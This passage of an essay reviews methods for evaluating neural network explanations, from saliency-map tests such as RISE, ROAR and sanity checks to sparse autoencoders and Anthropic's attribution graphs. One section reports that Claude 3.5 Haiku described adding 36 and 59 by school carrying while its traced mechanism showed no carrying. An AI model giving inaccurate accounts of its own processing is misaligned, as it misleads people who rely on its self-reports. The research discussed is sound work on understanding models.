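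This effect may not cancel out when researchers compare methods, because its size can depend on which pixels a map marks. Removing thousands of scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture, while removing one object leaves a picture with a hole in it. One of these pictures may be much less like the images the network was trained on than the other.

The choice of fill also matters. Black fill, for instance, hides a white sheep much better than it hides a black one. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if pixels are added to a plain background in an oval shape, a classifier may label the image "balloon" because of the outline. They used a blurred background for insertion to avoid such sharp edges. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but a different fill could change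 the scores and perhaps the order of the methods.

So some human judgement remains in the test. Nobody rates the maps, but somebody decides what counts as removing part of a picture.

### When deletion and insertion disagree

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) compared eleven methods, including one of their own, on 1,000 photographs and four networks. RISE had the best insertion score for every network. It did less well on deletion, coming eighth for the network EfficientNet. Their own method beat RISE on deletion for all four networks and was faster, taking between one and two seconds per photograph compared with more than eight for RISE.

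Novello and colleagues suggest that the shape of the maps is responsible. Deletion starts from the full photograph, so a map does well if it picks out a small, crucial region. Insertion starts from almost nothing, so a more spread-out map may restore useful secondary evidence sooner. RISE's maps are visibly more spread out than theirs. Their explanation seems plausible, though they didn't isolate the effect of spread by changing it alone.

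The two scores can conflict even when nothing is wrong with either. Suppose a different network adds 0.5 to its score for "woman" if the cooker, the cupboards or both are visible, and adds 0.4 if the woman is visible.

| Order of importance | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, cooker, cupboards | 0.483 | 0.583 |
| Cooker, woman, cupboards | 0.617 | 0.617 |

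Deleting the cooker first changes nothing, because the cupboards are still there. Restoring the cooker first raises the score more than restoring the woman would. The best order for deletion therefore starts with the woman, and the best order for insertion starts with the cooker or the cupboards. No single ranking is best for both, because the deletion score depends on what the network needs and the insertion score depends on what is enough by itself. Reporting only one score means choosing one of these two meanings of "important".

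### A masking method with a masking test

RISE finds important pixels by hiding parts of a photograph, and the deletion score checks them the same way. If hiding parts of the photograph has a side effect, it will affect both results.

Suppose the network responds to a dark rectangle over the window as if it were a garage door, and its score for "woman" falls. RISE would record lower scores whenever a mask hid the window, and would mark the window as important. The deletion test would then black out the window, produce the same drop and rate the map more highly for it, even though the window made no difference to the score in the original photograph.

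The published results suggest that this overlap does not guarantee a good score. The sliding-window method also hides parts of the picture, yet it scored worse than GradCAM, which hides nothing. RISE also led on insertion, where the background was blurred. But these results can't show how much of RISE's lead came from being tested with an operation so similar to its own.

Planting a cue in the training pictures gives a more independent check. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues extended RISE to networks that draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. They put a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training pictures, then trained a network on those pictures. When they moved the dot to an empty part of a picture, the network sometimes reported a fire hydrant there, and the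 saliency map marked the dot.

In another picture, the same network labelled a real hydrant "bottle", and the map marked the top of the hydrant. The researchers concluded that the top looked like the top of a bottle. That is a reasonable guess, but it came from the researchers, since the map shows only where the evidence was. The study also illustrates the method with selected pictures and an average map, and gives no figure for how often the maps marked the dot.

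### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to stop unfamiliar pictures from distorting the result. They made a saliency map for every training and test photograph, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. If the new network did badly, the removed pixels had been informative. They repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed, and trained five networks each time.

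They tried 18 versions of several saliency methods on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, a variant of them called Guided Backprop, and integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than a filter that finds edges without using the network. All three had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. Averaging the maps from several noisy copies of a photograph didn't help much, but squaring the values before averaging them helped a lot. The comparison did not include RISE.

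Retraining solves one problem but introduces another, because the new network may use different evidence from the old one. If we remove the cooker and the cupboards from every kitchen photograph and train again, the new network can learn to recognise women, and it may label the photographs better than the old one did. By this test the kitchen would seem unimportant, so a map that correctly showed the old network relying on it would score poorly.

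Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one the maps explain. They also note that removing pixels may not lower accuracy while other pixels carry the same information, and they remove pixels in several stages partly to find the point where accuracy drops. Removing pixels in stages helps with duplicated information, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

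Their test on artificial data has this ambiguity. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative ones. They took this as proof that retraining was needed.

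But the formula for the data implies that the original model did use those 12 features. All 16 features contained the same random disturbance in different strengths, and the best weighted sum uses the uninformative ones to help cancel it out of the informative ones. Removing the 12 therefore harmed the original model, but a new model could cancel the disturbance using the remaining four. The test without retraining correctly showed what the model used, which is what an explanation has to be faithful to. The test with retraining correctly showed where the data held information.

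A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map marks the woman precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a woman.

The shape of the holes also affects how much information they remove. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0 per cent when they removed random single pixels and 28.2 per cent when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice used any information about the network, but the rectangle looked like a far better explanation on this test. When single pixels are missing, the pixels around them still show much the same thing, but a large rectangle may remove the whole bird.

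The same bias appeared when they blurred real saliency maps, which makes the marked areas more solid. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the clues left by the shape of the holes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly reported that smoothing its own maps brought their results close to GradCAM's.

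Song and colleagues correctly stress that blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but this doesn't prove that every improvement was spurious. Averaging readings from several unreliable thermometers adds no information either, yet it usually gives a better estimate of the temperature. Blurring might remove noise from a map in the same way. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, since they contained no information about the network.

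### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) damaged the network and left the photograph unchanged. They reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone.

In the first check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. They made a new saliency map at each stage and compared it with the original. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and a combination of it with GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout, outlining a bird just as clearly when the network's weights were random.

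The second check shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. The network could memorise these labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of each digit, and a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

Part of the reason is how these networks process pictures. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a very small network that passes one filter over an image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the neurons around it are active. In an even area, such as clear sky, these neurons all behave alike. At the edge of an object, some are active and others are not, so the edge stands out in the map even if the filter is random.

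Integrated gradients had a different weakness. When the method measures from a black image, it multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the object in the picture can show through whatever the gradients are. The bird remained recognisable after several layers had become random. But the pluses and minuses, which mark evidence for and against the label, no longer matched those of the original map, and someone who looked only at the outline would miss this.

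These maps are hard for people to judge. Most people would hope to see a crisp outline of a bird, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can lead an observer to accept it as the reason for the network's decision. An observer couldn't tell from the outline, however carefully they looked, that the network had random weights. Running the method on a second, untrained network and comparing the maps shows whether the outline depends on what the first network learned.

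The check also has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used. It tested images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. With these images, Guided Backprop passed the check because it marked the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In a photograph with only one object, a map has little else to outline, which may make a method look less sensitive to the network than it is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

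The check can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the regions a map marks are the ones the network used. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, because every new set of weights would produce new speckles.

### Using people as well

Researchers were still using these tests in 2025 and 2026, and sometimes concluded more than the results supported. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the random-weights check on a new kind of image classifier. The maps changed a good deal, and the study concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

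In a 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues describe retraining after removal as widely used. They do not want researchers to abandon it, but recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores and not ranking methods by the scores alone. They expect similar problems in other tests that remove part of the input, although their experiments covered only images.

The tests fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score on one. The 2020 extension of RISE had some support of this kind. Its maps became unintelligible when the researchers randomised the network's weights. The maps also marked the planted dot and scored better than two other methods on deletion, insertion and the pointing game.

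That study also used human judges. The researchers showed workers on Mechanical Turk pairs of saliency maps, one from a strong network and one from a weak network, for 242 objects that both networks had identified correctly. Half of the responses favoured the map from the stronger network, and 27 per cent favoured the other. This suggests that the maps could help someone choose between two networks that had given the same answers. It can't show that the maps were faithful, since a stronger network may simply use evidence that looks more sensible to people.

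Saenko declined to say which of her two 2018 experiments was the better way to evaluate explanations. She told Boston University that researchers need both, because a computer has no human biases but people are the ones who will use the machine. Colin and colleagues' results support her view, since a score based on removing pixels did not predict which maps helped people. Saenko thought it more important to know whether such evaluations improve people's experience with a network, for example whether a self-driving car that explained its driving would help its user. She thought the answer was yes, but said a lot more research was needed.

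## When researchers read the path inside the network

Hiding parts of a photograph can show which parts affect a network's output, but not what the network does with them. To find that out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal numbers. They pick out parts of the network, work out what each one does, and trace how they influence one another on the way to an output. They know far more about networks than the workers who rated traces in 2018, and they can test their accounts by changing the network. But they still have to name each part by judging what a list of examples has in common.

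### Naming a single unit

A unit is a component of the network, such as an artificial neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter across a picture. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To name a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of inputs through the network, select those that activate the unit most, and describe what they share.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the name researchers give a neuron can depend on which collection of sentences they use. BERT is a language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, those that activated it most strongly began with a date and described an event, such as a battle in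 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing name for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the researchers asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Others contained the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, which is a combination of all the neurons with random weights. The rest contained random sentences.

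| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations for a neuron | 80% (20 of 25) | 8% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 82% (27 of 33) | 18% |
| At random | 14% (4 of 29) | 38% |

The last row shows that people sometimes see patterns where there are none, but not often enough to explain the other two rows. Most of the patterns were real, because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also covers a different part of the range, so its top ten are a different group of similar sentences. A subject shared by the top sentences therefore doesn't show that the neuron detects that subject.

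Bolukbasi and colleagues did find that, for about 2 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word's frequency changed steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections they used. That is much more than chance would produce, and it supports their advice to test a name on several collections.

For networks that process pictures, researchers can also generate an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a unit's activation. A dog's eye nearly always appears with a dog's face in photographs, so it is hard to tell from photographs which of the two activates the unit. Supporters of synthetic images hoped they would isolate the cause.

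Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

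Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different set of pictures to help them. People who saw no such pictures were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw synthetic pictures (68 in the abstract). Those who saw photographs or other aids did about as well as those who saw synthetic pictures. Simply choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63 per cent without using any information about the unit. The two researchers who led the project also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the public.

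People's accuracy varied widely between units. One unit, which seemed to be active for a yellow and black pattern, was easy to predict, but for most units people did only slightly better than chance. The patches also had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Still, the researchers had chosen photographs that should have made the task as easy as possible, and synthetic pictures gave no clear advantage over ordinary ones.

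### From units to features

Many units are active for several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of a layer as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

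activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each feature is a direction d together with its strength z on the current input. Training reduces the error in the sum and penalises the total strength, so most z values are zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and they also equal 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the one that uses only the third direction, because its total strength is 5 instead of 7. This doesn't show that the original network uses the third direction, because the preference for few features is an assumption that researchers build into the method.

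In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features in data where those features are already known. They invented 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four designs of autoencoder on the lists. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the numbers. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

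### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to make these graphs.

1. Train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons that produces nearly the same outputs from features. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had up to 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
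2. Run one prompt. Add a correction, called an error node, wherever the replacement differs from the original model, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that had little effect on the output.
5. Name the remaining features, group them, and draw a diagram.

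The third step is simple arithmetic:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If feature s has an activation of 2 and its weight to t is 0.5, it contributes 1 to t. The contributions add up exactly to t's total input, but only in the replacement. The corrections make the replacement's output match the original model's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that both models reach that output in the same way. Without corrections, the largest replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

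People make most of the decisions in the last two steps. They name a feature by looking at the texts where it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

Grouping features gives researchers' expectations more influence over the explanation. The researchers combine features that share "the facet which is important for the claim we are making". This is reasonable if three features are active on different forms of the word "digital" and all that matters is that the word starts with D. But it means that the claim influences the groups in a diagram that then helps to support it. One group labelled with Michael Jordan's name includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy". The researchers tried automatic grouping, but no method produced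 all the groups they needed.

Pruning involves a choice of threshold. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the choice had these effects:

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts that remain in the graph and have an interpretation. Published diagrams show even less than the graph, because the researchers leave out parts they consider boring, such as features for "this is a math problem". They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams account for.

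Finally, someone has to decide which graphs give a coherent explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are successes and call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". We can therefore learn little from a clear diagram about how clear the model's workings usually are.

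### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, the graph shows several parallel paths. On one, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into a feature for sums that end in 5. On another, features for the rough size of the numbers lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for sums near 92. Together these paths give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

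The feature for 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such entries. A feature is active when its total input passes a threshold. If part of that input depends on the first number and the rest on the second, the input for a + b is g(a) + h(b), and

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 pass the threshold, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too. So a feature that is active for every sum of 5, and for no other sum, cannot get its input directly from the two numbers, and the model needs a step in between.

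Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The graph for the answer in this longer exchange contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of the school method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its account resembles those of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, who gave reasons that someone who wasn't there could also have given.

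The account is partly right, because the traced path does use a memorised result for 6 and 9, but the path shows no carrying. This absence is weaker evidence than a visible step would be, since the graph leaves out inactive features and the process that forms the attention patterns, and nobody can interpret the error nodes. The graph is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses a rough sum and a last digit than that it uses no other method.

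Addition also gave the researchers an unusual chance to check their labels, because they could run every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot where each feature was active. The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the examples. Testing 7 + 8 distinguishes the two labels, because the sum ends in 5 without involving a 6 or a 9. A reader with only a list of texts may never see such a case. The researchers expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusing a request, where dozens of features may differ only slightly.

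### What the interventions support

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features inside the original model, usually by reversing the sign of their activations. Suppressing the last-digit features this way weakened the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are partly separate, as they appear in the graph.

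The effects on the answer were less tidy. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns, and that warning should also apply to this explanation of the 98.

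Academic citations provided a better test. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some citations where the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume ends in 9. In one citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, the model correctly predicted the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Damage to the model might have produced any wrong year, but if the feature performs addition, the year should end in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. The feature also appears to add numbers in text that doesn't mention addition.

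Because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, these interventions don't show how the model selects the two numbers or recognises that it should add them. Reversing a feature's sign may also put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, much as a black patch makes a photograph unnatural. The researchers chose the range of layers where each change had its largest effect, so the effects look stronger than they would with a fixed range. They also held earlier layers at set values during each change, which guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

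In broader checks, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly. The differences grew over later layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph deserves less confidence than a single link.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

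A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers often judge a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this and similar tests identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

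One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two methods always give the same output, but their steps differ. If A and B are both true, the first method computes "A or B" as true and then cancels it. In the second method, neither intermediate result is true. Someone who was wrong about which method a network uses would still predict every output correctly.

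The researchers found many circuits in this network with no error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. They then used a stricter test based on interventions. They took the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result, replaced their activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the proposed method predicted. Two different methods passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

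This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use interventions to determine which explanation is true. However, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so few tests could expose a wrong explanation. Researchers can test a language model on many more inputs, but it also has far more candidate circuits, too many for anyone to check. The experiment shows that more than one explanation can pass these tests, but it doesn't show how many competing explanations there are for how Claude adds.

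Some rival explanations may describe the same thing in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already explained addition in language models as a collection of rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead described something like a set of clocks, each tracking the remainder after division by a different number. A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, so the accounts overlap, although some features in Anthropic's graphs don't fit the clock description. Circuits are also only one way to describe a network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that described networks as machines moving between a limited number of states.

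A network may also use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that different versions of the same task can produce circuits that share few connections, and that a circuit found on one version can be a poor account of another. The usual procedure produces one circuit per task, so the result depends partly on what the researcher counts as one task. The study instead groups examples by how the model processes them and treats the groups as hypotheses to test.

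Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help people control it, two explanations that work equally well are both acceptable. That standard is probably enough for an engineer who wants to stop a network from using the kitchen to identify women, but not to support the claim that a model adds in one particular way.

### Predictions that could fail

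Researchers can guard against some of these errors by settling on an explanation before they test it. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not regroup the features to suit the results.

The prediction should also be likely to fail if the account is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggests that features for Texas are an intermediate step. The researchers replaced those features with features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It is hard to see why it would choose that city if the features did not represent the state. Getting a wrong answer by suppressing the Texas features would have been weak support, because many kinds of damage could make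 the answer wrong.

Researchers using this method can also find evidence against their own expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write rhyming couplets by choosing a suitable rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. But they found that features for candidate words, such as "rabbit", were already active before that line began, and changing these features altered the final word. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the features may sometimes be missing from the replacement model.

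Neither precaution shows whether a readable feature reflects anything the network has learned. To test this, researchers can apply the same method to a network with random weights, as randomisation checks do for saliency maps.

### Automatic labels and random networks

A replacement with millions of features has too many for people to name, so researchers often give the job to a language model. It reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description. A language model then receives the description and tries to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways of scoring the predictions:

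- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the texts that contain a token on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

This is forward prediction with a language model in place of a person.

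Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. At the largest size, features from the random copy had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained model, even though the random copy cannot write a sensible sentence. The gap was wider in the smaller models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random numbers in place of words, so that the same word never had a consistent representation. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows that the scoring method does not simply give every feature a high score.

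The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A feature that is active on only one word is easy to describe and predict. Random weights can preserve differences between words, so an autoencoder can find such a feature even if the network has learned nothing, which means a good label is not evidence of learning.

Another measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and higher if its activation is more spread out. Features in later layers were more spread out in trained networks, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things, but not in random networks. The researchers therefore conclude that the average scores are insufficient, and do not claim that the method finds nothing in trained networks.

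Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They left the language model unchanged but kept parts of the autoencoder random, or close to random, during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit the model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. One version was a fairly weak control, because its directions only had to keep a similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other, so it could still learn a lot in training. Neither study tested the kind of replacement that Anthropic used for its graphs, but both show that a high labelling score needs to be compared with a random baseline.

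### Whether a language model is a neutral labeller

A language model learned to describe things from text that people wrote, so it is likely to favour the same kinds of description as people do. Given sentences about the meaning of songs, it will probably write "questions about song meanings", just as a person would. The prediction score would expose the mistake if some of the test sentences came from Wikipedia, but not if they all came from Quora, like the original examples. Replacing the person with a program does not remove the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because it lies partly in the choice of examples.

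The labeller also has to put its answer into words. If a network uses a combination of conditions with no short name, every brief description will predict that feature badly, and researchers who keep only high-scoring features will discard it. The remaining features will make the network look more like a person's idea of the task than it is. Herman predicted the same selection effect for human ratings, except that here the measure gives higher scores to features people have words for.

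Heap and colleagues used the same version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to write the descriptions and to make predictions from them. If the model attaches an unusual meaning to a phrase when writing a description, it may read the phrase the same way when making predictions. The description would then score well but mislead a person. Researchers could test for this by having people, or an unrelated model, make some of the predictions.

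Automatic labelling still has an advantage over an expert's impression, because its mistakes can show up as failed predictions, but only if the tests include examples on which competing labels disagree. For example, a labeller that mislabelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5 could score very well unless it was tested on a case like 7 + 8, which also ends in 5 but doesn't involve adding 6 and 9.
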